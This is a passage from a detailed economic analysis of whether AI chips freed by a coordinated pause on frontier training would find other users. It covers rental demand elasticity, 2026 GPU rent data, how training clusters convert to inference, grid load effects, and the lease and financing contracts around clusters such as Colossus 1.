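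If demand for chips follows a straight line, rent must fall by a fraction 1/(3*e*) for users to take up 4 million more chips, where *e* is the elasticity at the starting point. Rent falls by a third if the elasticity is 1 and by two thirds if it is 0.5. Some chips stand idle if it is below about 0.44, which is more than double the threshold in the first version. Nobody has observed rents far enough below today's to know which demand curve is more accurate.

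### How strongly demand responds to price

The best available estimate of the elasticity of demand is for tokens rather than chips. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) put the short-run elasticity for language models at just above 1, though they call this estimate preliminary.

When chip rents fall, token prices fall by a smaller percentage, because they also cover the provider's other costs and profit. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) compares market prices for two of Meta's open models with the estimated cost of renting GPUs to run them, and concludes that providers charged less than twice the rental cost, so rent made up at least half the price. If providers pass on a 10% cut in rents, tokens become at least 5% cheaper, and if the elasticity of demand for tokens is 1, people use at least 5% more of them. That implies an elasticity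 of demand for chips between 0.5 and 1.

This is well above the 0.21 threshold and only slightly above 0.44. It also applies best to open models that many companies compete to sell. OpenAI and Anthropic set the prices of their own models and don't have to pass on a fall in rents. Other large uses of computing capacity, such as the recommendation systems at Meta and Google, don't involve selling tokens.

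*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sent through the model marketplace OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic. Businesses with critical tasks pay high prices for models they trust, while hobbyists and automated software jobs move to whatever is cheap. Some very cheap models attracted so much extra use that total consumption rose, an effect called the Jevons paradox. The study draws partly on the heavy use of expensive models, which are usually also better, so it is hard to tell how much use of the same model would change if only its price changed.

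Later evidence is mixed. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that AI spending had stalled by early December 2026, partly because use had not grown enough to make up for falling token prices. Demand may still have responded to the lower prices. If total spending stayed level while prices fell, use must have risen about as fast as prices fell, which is consistent with an elasticity of 1. Some of the extra use presumably came from new customers who would have arrived anyway, so the response to price alone was probably smaller.

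Tokens may also be getting cheaper because users are switching models. Citadel Securities suggests that increasingly cost-conscious customers are moving to cheaper or more efficient models when they don't need the best one. Many of those models need less computing per token, so token use could grow without using many more chips.

A US export rule provided a more realistic test in November 2026. It threatened the business of data centres in Asia that had counted on renting computing to Chinese customers. They began offering the spare capacity to American buyers, The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports. The rent for an Nvidia B300, one of the newest chips, fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, but was still 58% higher than a year before.

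So far, owners seem to be following the avoidable-cost rule by looking for new tenants and accepting lower rents. But rents had already begun to fall in October, and nobody reported how many chips had lost their tenants. Without that number, an elasticity can't be calculated from the 7%.

### Rents and shortages in 2026

For most of 2026, users outside the frontier laboratories had trouble getting enough computing capacity. Inference startups, which rent chips and sell access to models running on them, had so much trouble securing capacity that some began buying their own chips, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. AI server sellers raised their prices by 25% to 45% after customers had signed contracts, and most buyers paid, according to TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices*. Those buyers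 included trading firms such as Jane Street and Optiver, which have money to spend and would not be part of a pause.

A queue of unserved customers makes the freed capacity easier to absorb, because those customers would take chips at the old price. If the queue in the example amounts to 1 million H100e, the elasticity threshold drops from 0.21 to 0.15.

Sometimes the shortage was of places to plug chips in. In October 2025, Microsoft's Satya Nadella worried about having chips in inventory and no powered buildings ready for them, according to a collection of executives' remarks compiled by the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz. A pause would free chips that already have power and cooling, which makes them more useful to a new tenant than the same number of uninstalled chips.

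Rents reflected the shortage. An H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 in August, according to Silicon Data figures in the Russian report *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). Rents for H100s and B200s first fell to about 23% below their January level before recovering in the spring, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which uses data from the price tracker Ornn. By April, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, rented for $4.08 an hour, 48% more than 60 days earlier (Tunguz, *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, 2026).

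By October, H200 rental prices had risen 160% since January and H100 prices 35%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. The figures come from Ornn via the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* gives 143% and 54% from the same source, so these figures are only a rough guide.

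The market for AI computing capacity weakened in November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply", and the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews relays the details in *AI算力市場變天？* (2026). An executive at an inference company said multi-year rents for some of the most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% in a few weeks. On-demand B200 rents fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, according to Ornn. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

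SpaceX, which rents out much of xAI's computing, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. It was also looking for a tenant for about 50,000 H200s because Anthropic reportedly would not renew its lease. It was asking about $5 an hour for each, against a market price of $6.53. Sen reports these figures from SemiAnalysis in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, and none of the companies had confirmed them.

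If they are right, a large owner expected to rent out a cluster again, after a frontier developer left it, at about a quarter below the market price. The new rent would still be about 30 times the cost of electricity. But only one developer was leaving, and the 4 million H100e in the example is about 80 times the size of that cluster.

Analysts disagreed about what SpaceX's price cuts meant. New Street Research thought the company was bringing small customers closer to the bulk rates Anthropic and Google already paid, and did not see a price collapse, according to CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026). Musk said rents were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, while large clusters suited to training were becoming more expensive, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁* (2026).

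Musk is selling those clusters, so he has a reason to say this. Even if he is right, his claim is poor evidence that demand would stay strong during a pause. Most of the people who pay extra for large training clusters want to train large models, and a coordinated pause would remove many of them from the market.

By early December, rental indexes were fairly stable again, and World Journal reports a view that the problem may be how capacity is distributed rather than total demand. Some startups had reserved too much and were quietly renting out the excess, as The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* also reports. One broker had expected AI companies to start renting out their clusters whenever they were not training new models. A pause would require them to do roughly the same, but on a much larger scale and all at once.

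These prices are hard to compare because sources measure them differently. Some indexes track completed rentals and others track offers. In mid-October, actual H100 rentals averaged $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53 and Nebius charged $4.50. The Business Times reported $7.19 for the B300, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported $10.85 later the same month. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes a weighted average of prices from large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces, combined with surveys of contract prices. The published data also come mostly from neoclouds, although a handful of much larger companies own most of the chips.

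None of this brings rents close to the cost of electricity. The rent for an H100 would have to fall about 75% from $2.74 to reach even the cautious 25% threshold, and the largest fall reported in November was 40%.

### A few months of growth, all at once

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, a rate at which it grows by about a third every three months. The 4 million H100e in the example would increase the other users' computing by roughly the same proportion. The market absorbed growth at that rate in 2026 while most rents were rising.

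However, much of the new capacity went to the companies that would be pausing. Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of the tight supply and of the roughly 30% rise in GPU-hour prices by May.

Other users were probably expanding quickly too. In Epoch AI's illustration of the two companies' rising share, the rest of the market still grows to 2.75 times its size in the first year. At that pace, other users would absorb 4 million extra chips in three to four months without any fall in price. That estimate holds only if no other new chips arrive in the meantime, but a great many would.

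The growth figures are therefore more useful for judging a year-long pause than a six-week one. In a short pause, most of the adjustment would have to come from lower prices or from customers already waiting.

### Spare capacity in inference fleets

Some of the likely new users already have idle chips. Companies that serve models to the public need enough chips for the busiest hour of the day, because loading a model onto more chips takes too long when traffic suddenly rises. On one marketplace, the busiest hour had 2.6 times as much traffic as the quietest. Zhu calculates that a fleet just large enough for that peak would be 69% busy on average, or 63% with a 10% safety margin.

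Zhu simulates a fleet of 512 accelerators serving three models, using a real daily traffic pattern. Urgent requests occupy 49% of the simulated chips on average, ranging from 33% to 68% over the day. The figures for real companies may differ.

If all 4 million freed chips went into service at 63% utilisation, they would all count as in use but do the work of about 2.5 million fully busy chips.

Spare hours on chips that serve urgent requests would also compete with the chips freed by a pause. Providers already try to fill those hours with work that can wait, such as processing documents overnight, and commonly charge half the normal price for it. With invented numbers, if half of the 12 million H100e held by other users served urgent requests at 63% utilisation, their idle time would already provide the equivalent of about 2.2 million chips for work that can wait. A chip can also process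 more requests together when nobody needs an immediate answer, so this work needs fewer chips than the same amount of urgent work.

Zhu's pricing results also show a weakness in the avoidable-cost rule. A provider that sets its own prices makes the most profit from requests that can wait by charging halfway between the price for urgent requests and the cost of the spare capacity. If urgent requests sell for $10 per million tokens and the spare capacity costs $1, the best price is $5.50. Customers willing to pay $3 would more than cover the cost, but the provider turns them away because serving them would mean charging everyone less.

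The same reasoning applies to whole clusters. In the constant-elasticity example with an elasticity of 0.5, the other users rent a third more chips but pay 25% less in total. Any small owner still gains by renting out its freed chips, but a cloud company with a large market share might earn more by leaving some switched off, since its other customers would eventually pay lower rents too. Competition limits how much capacity it can withhold, and Zhu notes that resellers already offer inference capacity well below list prices.

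### If the pause also weakens demand

The example so far assumes that the other users want as much computing after the pause begins as before. They may want less, because new models are one of the main reasons people use more computing.

The shortage in the spring of 2026 followed this pattern. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* links a 40% rise in H100 rents to soaring demand for Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus model and its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's annualised revenue nearly tripled in a quarter, from $9 billion to over $25 billion. New open models and newly funded startups added to the demand. Rents rose especially for newer chips. The difference in rent between a B200 and an older H200 had shrunk to 28 cents in November 2025, but widened again to $1.80 after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February, according to Tunguz. This is weak evidence that the launch widened the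 gap, because it is a single case and much else was happening in the same months.

A pause would stop new models from arriving, but it wouldn't make the existing ones worse. In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, the price people will pay depends on a model's quality as well as on the number of tokens sold:

price = *ωf*(quality) − *δ* × tokens sold

Here *f* rises with quality, and *ω* and *δ* are constants. Each customer has a minimum quality and buys nothing from a model that falls below it. In this theory, if a pause stops quality from improving, existing customers have no reason to leave, so current demand stays the same. Demand stops growing, though, because the customers waiting for a better model never start buying.

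Older data from OpenRouter point the same way. Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that new models gain users quickly and then level off within weeks. Some releases bring in new users, while others mostly take them from competing models. Missing a few releases that mostly shift users between models would hardly affect total use. But a long pause would miss several that bring in new users, which would slow the growth that is supposed to absorb the freed chips.

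A pause that coincided with a general fall in AI spending would be a more serious problem. There were some signs of such a fall in late 2026. Besides the stalled spending, OpenAI was struggling to raise money even after lowering its target from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by World Journal. Investors might also respond to a pause by cutting funding for startups, which are among the most likely customers to rent spare chips.

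If the other users want 10% less computing at the old price when the pause begins, the elasticity below which some chips would sit idle rises from 0.21 to 0.28, assuming elasticity is constant. If they want 25% less, it rises to 0.42, still slightly below the range of 0.5 to 1 that the token prices suggest.

Much more capacity could go unused if the demand curve is a straight line. With an elasticity of 0.5, the pause and a 25% fall in spending would together leave about 3.6 million H100e idle, nearly as many as the pause had freed. On the same assumptions, either one alone would cut rents to a third of their old level, but every chip would still be in use.

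## Whether clusters built for training can do other work

Customers can use freed chips only if the chips suit their work. This is a small obstacle for most chips, because the Nvidia GPUs that train models can also run them for users. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt cluster of about 83,000 GB200 GPUs at Meta that can run either training or inference. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected Fairwater, the company's group of very large AI sites, to do training first and then data generation and inference, rather than serve "only for one workload forever".

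The network, software and power supply around the chips are harder to reuse, and how much has to change depends on the new job.

### What a large training run needs

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. Software divides a batch of data among the chips, and each chip works out how its share should change the model. The chips then combine their results over the network and update the model. Every chip has to finish before any can start the next step, as *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains, so thousands of them work and wait at the same time.

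One slow chip delays all the others on the same job. When a circuit in Meta's cluster nears its power limit, the company slows every chip on that circuit a little, because slowing a few of them a lot would delay the job more.

The chips also need very fast links to each other. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026) notes that training a model with a trillion parameters means spreading it across the memory of tens of thousands of GPUs. Meta's cluster has a separate back-end network for this, which gives each GPU 800 gigabits per second, compared with 200 on the front-end network that handles everything else. The back-end switches use 8% to 9% of the site's power.

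Finally, a training run needs a lot of power for a long time. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that large runs keep chips at or near full power for several days to several months.

### What inference needs

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares the two stages of inference with training. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. This resembles training, and its speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can calculate. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory again, along with a cache of intermediate results from the conversation so far.

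Suppose a model has 67 gigabytes of weights and uses all of them for every token. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.35 terabytes a second. Reading the weights once takes 20 milliseconds, so one user can get at most 50 tokens a second, however fast the chip calculates. The chip can serve other users with the same reading of the weights, but each user needs a separate cache, and all the caches must fit in the remaining 13 gigabytes of memory.

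Engineers describe this limit with the roofline model:

calculations per second ≤ the smaller of peak calculation speed and (memory bandwidth × calculations per byte read)

Decode does few calculations for each byte it reads. In Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, it reads roughly 100 times as much data per calculation as prefill does, according to *FengHuang* (2025). In long conversations, the cache can grow as large as the model, and *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that reading the cache then limits speed more than the model's size does.

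People waiting for an answer also expect it within seconds, and more of them wait during the day than at night. An inference service therefore needs capacity that follows daily demand and, for some tasks, sites close to its users.

### Which parts of a training cluster carry over

Decode leaves much of a training chip's computing power unused. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023) found in simulation that a chip kept 95.3% of its performance with half its computing units and half its on-chip buffers. The mismatch has probably grown since, because calculation speed improves faster than memory bandwidth, as Ma and Patterson point out.

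The memory is also useful for inference, and so are some of the fast links, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip and has to run across several linked servers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running one of DeepSeek's models on 96 H100s in 12 servers, with up to five times the output of a simpler arrangement on the same hardware. But decode sends small, frequent messages, for which Ma and Patterson consider a short delay more important than high bandwidth. The links between distant parts of an 83,000-chip cluster would also carry little traffic, since 96 chips are a tiny part of it.

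The same storage can serve both training and inference. DeepSeek built a single file system that supplies training data, saves copies of a model during training and holds the cache for inference.

The power supply should also be sufficient. Meta sized its cluster for pretraining, which it expected to draw the most power, and decode may need less. A GB200's memory bandwidth is the same at 1,000 watts as at 1,200 but 15% lower at 800, so an operator could probably lower the power limit to 1,000 watts for decode without losing much speed.

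This waste has little effect on whether an existing cluster stays in use, because the owner has already paid for the extra links and computing units. It matters more to someone about to build. During a long pause, companies could build cheaper sites for inference and charge less than the owners of converted training clusters, but that would take a year or two.

### From the easiest reuse to the hardest

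The easiest change is for the developer to use the chips for its own experiments or to serve its customers. Experiments use the same software as the halted run, on smaller groups of chips. To run inference for customers, the developer saves the state of the training run, stops it, and loads a finished model along with the software that serves it.

DeepSeek serves customers on all of its inference machines during the busiest hours and returns some of them to research and training each night, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Switching machines between the two kinds of work therefore takes hours at most. But DeepSeek built its system to do this, and a developer that had never served customers from its training cluster would probably need longer the first time.

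Generating synthetic data is almost as easy, and so is generating rollouts, which are the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. Both are forms of inference in which no user is waiting for the answer. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says that pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, evaluation and synthetic data each have their own requirements, but Converge Digest reports that the Fairwater sites can switch between most of these jobs as needed.

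Rollouts mainly change how work is scheduled. *Frontier* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how rollouts arrive in bursts, with a few long attempts still running after the others have finished. The chips that have finished sit idle unless the software assigns them other work. The larger difficulty is that rollouts are usually run to improve a model, so a pause on training may forbid them.

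Batch jobs for customers, such as transcribing videos or summarising documents overnight, come next. They can run far from the customer and stop for a while if something breaks. The developer has to bring the customers' data to the site and keep it separate from its own. Moving the data is rarely the slow part. A petabyte, far more than most text jobs involve, takes about 22 hours over a 100-gigabit line.

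Interactive service needs more preparation, partly because speed depends on how the operator divides a model among the chips. Feng and colleagues estimate that testing 100 arrangements on 64 H100s takes 12,800 to 25,600 GPU-hours, or 8 to 17 days. An owner with 6,400 idle chips could run all 100 tests at once and finish in two to four hours. Most teams skip these tests and use cautious default settings, which give a fifth to a third of the possible output. Chips with those settings would still count fully towards the absorbed share.

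Distance is a smaller problem for text than Pultz's picture of abandoned remote sites suggests. Light takes about 15 milliseconds to travel 3,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so the round trip to a site that far away delays the start of an answer by about 30 milliseconds and doesn't slow the tokens that follow. Someone reading the answer on a screen would hardly notice the delay. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) counts conversational assistants, along with self-driving cars, among the services that need a response within milliseconds, which may be right for spoken conversation.

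A remote site wouldn't need an unusually fast connection either. At the speeds LMSYS reported, and at four bytes per token, 83,000 GPUs would receive and send at most about 25 gigabits of text a second. That is an eighth of the bandwidth Meta's front-end network provides for a single GPU. Images and video would need far more.

The country a cluster is in can matter more than its distance from customers. Anthropic says that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing in their own region to comply with rules on where data may be kept. A cluster in Louisiana can't meet that need for a European bank, and moving the chips is hard. Ardestani and colleagues consider it impractical to move GPU racks even within a site, because technicians would have to lay much of the fibre again.

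Some training sites also have less backup power than a normal data centre. Converge Digest reports that Microsoft left out the usual second power feed for Fairwater's GPU racks. Microsoft still aims for 99.99% power availability, which allows about 53 minutes of outages a year. An operator that could redirect requests to another site would probably find that acceptable.

The best-documented conversion is Colossus 1, which Anthropic rents from SpaceX. Stratechery reports that its GPUs were originally used to train models, and TechInformed says they include H100s, H200s and GB200s. In May 2026 Anthropic said it would have access to all of the site's more than 220,000 GPUs within the month and would use them to serve Claude subscribers. This was only a plan, and the companies may have started preparing before they announced it, but it suggests that a very large cluster can be switched from training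 to serving another company's models in weeks.

Another company's training run would suit the hardware best, since it could use the fast links that inference leaves unused. To change users, the owner has to remove its own data, divide the network so that several customers can't see each other's work, and give each customer storage and access. A single customer with its own software might be ready within days, while dozens of small ones would take longer. These times are guesses, because there is no well-documented case at this scale.

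Scientific computing is the hardest use to arrange quickly. Many simulations of weather, materials or fluids need 64-bit arithmetic, while AI chips get most of their speed from 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Moving programs that already run on GPUs could take days or weeks, but rewriting other programs for GPUs could take longer than the pause. Classified research would also need a site with government security clearance, which most commercial training sites presumably lack. AI models for science, such as those that predict protein shapes, avoid most of these problems because they run much like any other AI model.

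### Nvidia GPUs, other chips and chips that never trained

More companies could use a cluster of Nvidia GPUs than one of Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, because most AI companies write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. This hardly matters to a developer that already uses TPUs or Trainium. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on all three kinds of chip, so it could switch a TPU or Trainium cluster from training Claude to serving it with software it already has.

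A new user might have to adapt its software first. DeepSeek's V4 model ran poorly at release on AMD's GPUs, which compete with Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's engineers had made it more than 100 times faster by the 26th day. Adapting software to TPUs or Trainium may be easier or harder, and many models will already run well on them. But a similar delay would use up more than half of a six-week pause. A startup would probably prefer to wait for an Nvidia GPU, so keeping freed TPUs and Trainium chips busy would depend more on their current users, and on Google and Amazon themselves.

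Some companies make chips mainly for inference. The WSE-3 from Cerebras is a chip the size of a dinner plate, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. It reads that memory about 6,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its own, so it can generate tokens very quickly. According to Stratechery, it is poorly suited to large training runs because the links between chips are too weak. Its memory is also small for today's models, and Ma and Patterson note that both Cerebras and Groq, which makes a similar chip, later had to add external memory.

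A pause in training would not free any inference chips, because they weren't used for training. They would keep running inference and compete with the freed GPUs for customers, especially those who pay extra for speed. The consulting firm Deloitte forecast that inference chips would bring in more than $50 billion in 2026, compared with $200 billion or more for general-purpose AI chips. It expected most AI computing, including inference, to stay on the general-purpose chips.

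### How the electrical load changes

Switching from training to other work would affect the electricity grid even if the chips used the same amount of energy. During training, thousands of chips stop calculating at the same moment to exchange results, so the site's power use falls. *EasyRider* (2026) puts the drop at 80% to 95% of the load in a fraction of a second, repeated every few seconds. Mughees and colleagues describe a fall towards the 20% to 25% of full power that idle chips draw. A large site's demand can rise or fall by tens to hundreds of megawatts within a second, according to Bashir and colleagues, which is faster than power stations can adjust.

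Operators can smooth these swings. Meta's software fills the gaps with useless calculations that draw up to 800 watts per GPU, and it slows training by less than 3%. This keeps the load on the grid steady, but the site uses extra electricity.

Inference requests arrive at different moments, so the load changes gradually over the day. Suppose a site in training draws 140 megawatts nine tenths of the time and 40 megawatts the rest, for an average of 130 megawatts. If it switches to inference and draws between 110 megawatts at night and 150 in the afternoon, its average could stay the same, as could its daily use of 3,120 megawatt-hours. The grid would no longer have to handle drops of 100 megawatts every few seconds, but it would have to supply more power in the afternoon, when many other customers also want it.

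In practice the site would probably use less energy. In Zhu's simulated fleet, urgent requests kept 33% to 68% of the chips busy, depending on the time of day. If power use rises linearly with the number of busy chips, a 150-megawatt site with that pattern would draw about 70 to 115 megawatts. Batch jobs could fill the quiet hours and bring the load back up.

A site running inference is also less able to help the grid in an emergency. An operator can save a training run and stop it for an hour, but Mughees and colleagues point out that interactive requests can't wait. Spreading inference over many small sites would even out some of the demand, and Bashir and colleagues put a typical inference site at 10 to 30 megawatts. But a converted training campus would concentrate hundreds of megawatts in one place.

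Starting a pause could disrupt the power grid. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in Virginia caused data centres to stop drawing about 1.5 gigawatts from the grid within seconds, which regulators compared to the sudden loss of a large nuclear plant. If several developers stopped their training runs in the same minute, they could cause a similar shock. They could avoid it by shutting down over a few hours, in an order agreed with the grid operators.

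### Chips that could do the work but may not

The owner of a suitable cluster may still choose not to offer it to new users. On an earnings call in late 2024, Nadella said Microsoft was turning away companies that wanted to rent plain GPUs to train their own models, as Glenn Lockwood records. The customers were willing to pay, but Microsoft preferred to use its chips for inference and its own products. A paused developer might also turn outsiders away, to protect its models or to restart on time.

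## Whether leases, resale and power contracts let capacity change hands

Several companies usually have a stake in the cluster a developer trains on. One owns the chips, and a lender may have a claim on them. A cloud provider, often the chip owner, runs the machines and rents them to the developer. A landlord owns the building, and a utility supplies the electricity. Stopping a training run doesn't end any of their contracts.

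The table gives the usual position. Actual contracts vary, and companies rarely publish them in full.

| Company | What it pays during a pause | What it could hand to someone else | Whose consent it would probably need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Fees for the computing it has reserved | Its right to use the chips | The cloud provider |
| Cloud provider or chip owner | Loan repayments, rent and electricity | The chips | The developer, until its contract ends, and the lender |
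| Landlord | Its own loans and upkeep | The building and its power supply | The current tenant, until its lease ends |
| Lender | Nothing | The chips, if the borrower defaults | Usually nobody |
| Electricity supplier | The cost of its power stations or purchases | Power the site doesn't use | Usually nobody |

Most of the money comes from the developer. As long as the developer keeps paying, the cloud provider can pay everyone else, and none of them has to do anything about a cluster that has stopped training.

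### What the developer still has to pay

Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade. About 80% of that, or $414 billion, was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, which relays the report.

Anthropic's public filings give a different breakdown. The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, counts $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals, or that one side can terminate. These commitments may leave room to cut back, but nearly all of the spending is for later years. In the year to September 2027, Anthropic expects to spend about $4.3 billion under these arrangements and about $45.8 billion under its longer-term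 committed contracts, so a pause during that year would leave most of the bill in place.

Some commitments leave more freedom over timing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. Anthropic could spend less during a pause and make up the difference later if that minimum applies only to the ten-year total, but it would have much less flexibility if the contract also sets yearly minimums.

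Anthropic also leases chips directly, with five-year lease payments totaling $125.2 billion before interest, and Broadcom may finance up to $42 billion of its infrastructure, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that the notes cover the chip rent and that the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being due in cash. If Anthropic had borrowed the full amount, a six-week pause would add about $435 million in interest, even if the chips sat idle. Rijo also notes that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so a pause that hurt sales could also reduce Anthropic's funding.

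A developer might argue that the pause excuses it from paying for the computing capacity it has contracted for. That argument would be weak if the developer had joined the pause voluntarily. A legal ban on training would give it a better case, but the provider could reply that the chips are available and that the law allows other work on them. If the law required the chips to be switched off, the provider could no longer deliver the capacity, and the developer would have a much stronger claim to stop paying. The result would depend on what each contract says about changes in the law.

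### Whether take-or-pay contracts leave chips idle

A take-or-pay contract gives the developer a reason to keep the chips busy, even with low-value work. The fee is fixed and usually includes electricity, so another hour of use costs the developer almost nothing.

Anthropic would probably have more valuable work than that. Tom's Hardware quotes the company describing a "compute-constrained environment" in which customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers. Additional customers would probably bring in less per dollar, since Anthropic presumably serves the most valuable ones first. But even at a tenth of the average, each dollar of computing moved from training to customers would bring in 68 cents, and Anthropic has to pay for that computing anyway.

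The cloud provider does slightly better if the chips sit idle, because it collects the same fee and saves on electricity. For a 300-megawatt site, the savings would be about $30 million over six weeks at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The provider therefore has no reason to complain or to look for another user.

Many cloud contracts forbid customers to resell raw computing. A developer with such a contract can't pass its rented chips to an outsider, but it can still use them for experiments. If it has no use for the chips itself, it could run a model on them and sell the output, which is the kind of business it rented them for.

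A provider can agree to waive a ban on subletting. Suppose a developer is paying $5 an hour for each chip it has no use for, and another company will pay $2.50. If the developer and the provider split that money equally, each gets an extra $1.25 per chip-hour, and the provider spends perhaps 15 cents of its share on additional electricity.

The provider might still refuse to allow the sublet, because the other company might otherwise rent different chips from it at the full price of $5. The risk of losing a full-price customer is a more convincing reason for contracts to leave chips idle than the take-or-pay clause itself. This risk would also be more common in a coordinated pause, when a provider may have several paused tenants and unsold chips of its own.

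When a developer gives up chips it rents by the month, the provider loses the income and has to find a new customer. The length of the contract largely determines whether the developer or the provider has to find other work for the chips. At CoreWeave, it would mostly be the developers, because the company's March 2025 prospectus attributed 96% of its 2024 revenue to committed contracts, which generally require customers to pay whether or not they use the capacity.

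### Lenders and landlords

A loan secured on chips usually also gives the lender a claim on the borrower's contract with its customer, because the customer's payments repay the loan. CoreWeave arranged to borrow up to about $7.6 billion this way in 2024, through a subsidiary set up to hold the chips and the contracts.

A lender has little reason to object if the developer switches from training to inference. It may well object if the developer leaves and a startup takes over, even at a higher rent, because the startup is more likely to go bankrupt. A sublet is easier to accept because the original developer still owes the full fee, even if the new user fails to pay.

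If a paused developer stopped paying altogether, the lender could eventually take the chips. It would want to rent out or sell them quickly, but might first have to deal with the borrower's bankruptcy and find a company to run the site. The chips could sit idle in the meantime, even if customers were waiting.

Data-centre leases generally last longer than contracts for chips. *Economics of the AI Build-Out* (Burch, 2025) gives an average lease of seven years, and the newest leases can be much longer. At the end of November 2025, Oracle reported $248 billion of lease commitments that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Its largest reported cloud contract, with OpenAI, lasts about five years.

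Oracle would eventually have to find other customers for those buildings, even without a pause. If OpenAI paused training but kept paying, Oracle could keep paying its landlords. If OpenAI left, Oracle would still owe the rent and would have a strong incentive to find another customer. The landlords would receive the same rent either way, so they would have little reason to interfere unless another company wanted to take over a lease.

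### How Colossus 1 changed hands

Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 shows how such contracts work in practice. Both companies were still training models, and they agreed to the lease for business reasons unrelated to a pause.

xAI built the cluster for its own use. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) traces its construction from April 2024, when work began on a former Electrolux building. By February 2025, it had about 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s, and xAI added about 30,000 B200s that July. Epoch puts the total at 276,000 H100e and the capital cost at $12.9 billion.

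By 2026, xAI was training its next model, Grok 5, at the newer Colossus 2 site nearby, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). xAI also had fewer customers than its rivals, and Stratechery suggests that this low usage let SpaceX both train new models and run existing ones at Colossus 2. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that SpaceX's AI business had made an operating loss of about $6.4 billion the year before. Renting out the older cluster brought in money immediately.

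Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. It would get the whole site, with more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 GPUs, within the month. Anthropic doubled some Claude Code usage limits the same day.

Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came online. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the approximate total. The full rate is $15 billion a year, the figure Epoch AI uses, which includes payment for part of Colossus 2. The agreements covered about 325,000 GPUs, so Anthropic was paying about $5.27 per GPU-hour at that rate.

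The handover probably happened on about that schedule. SpaceX attributed 19.5% of its second-quarter revenue, or about $1.5 billion, to an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg later identified as Anthropic. That revenue could only have come from May and June, when Anthropic paid a reduced fee, so SpaceX must have delivered substantial capacity by the end of June. Epoch's satellite images show no major changes to the site between February and mid-June.

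The companies then expanded the deal, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, shows by comparing their filings.

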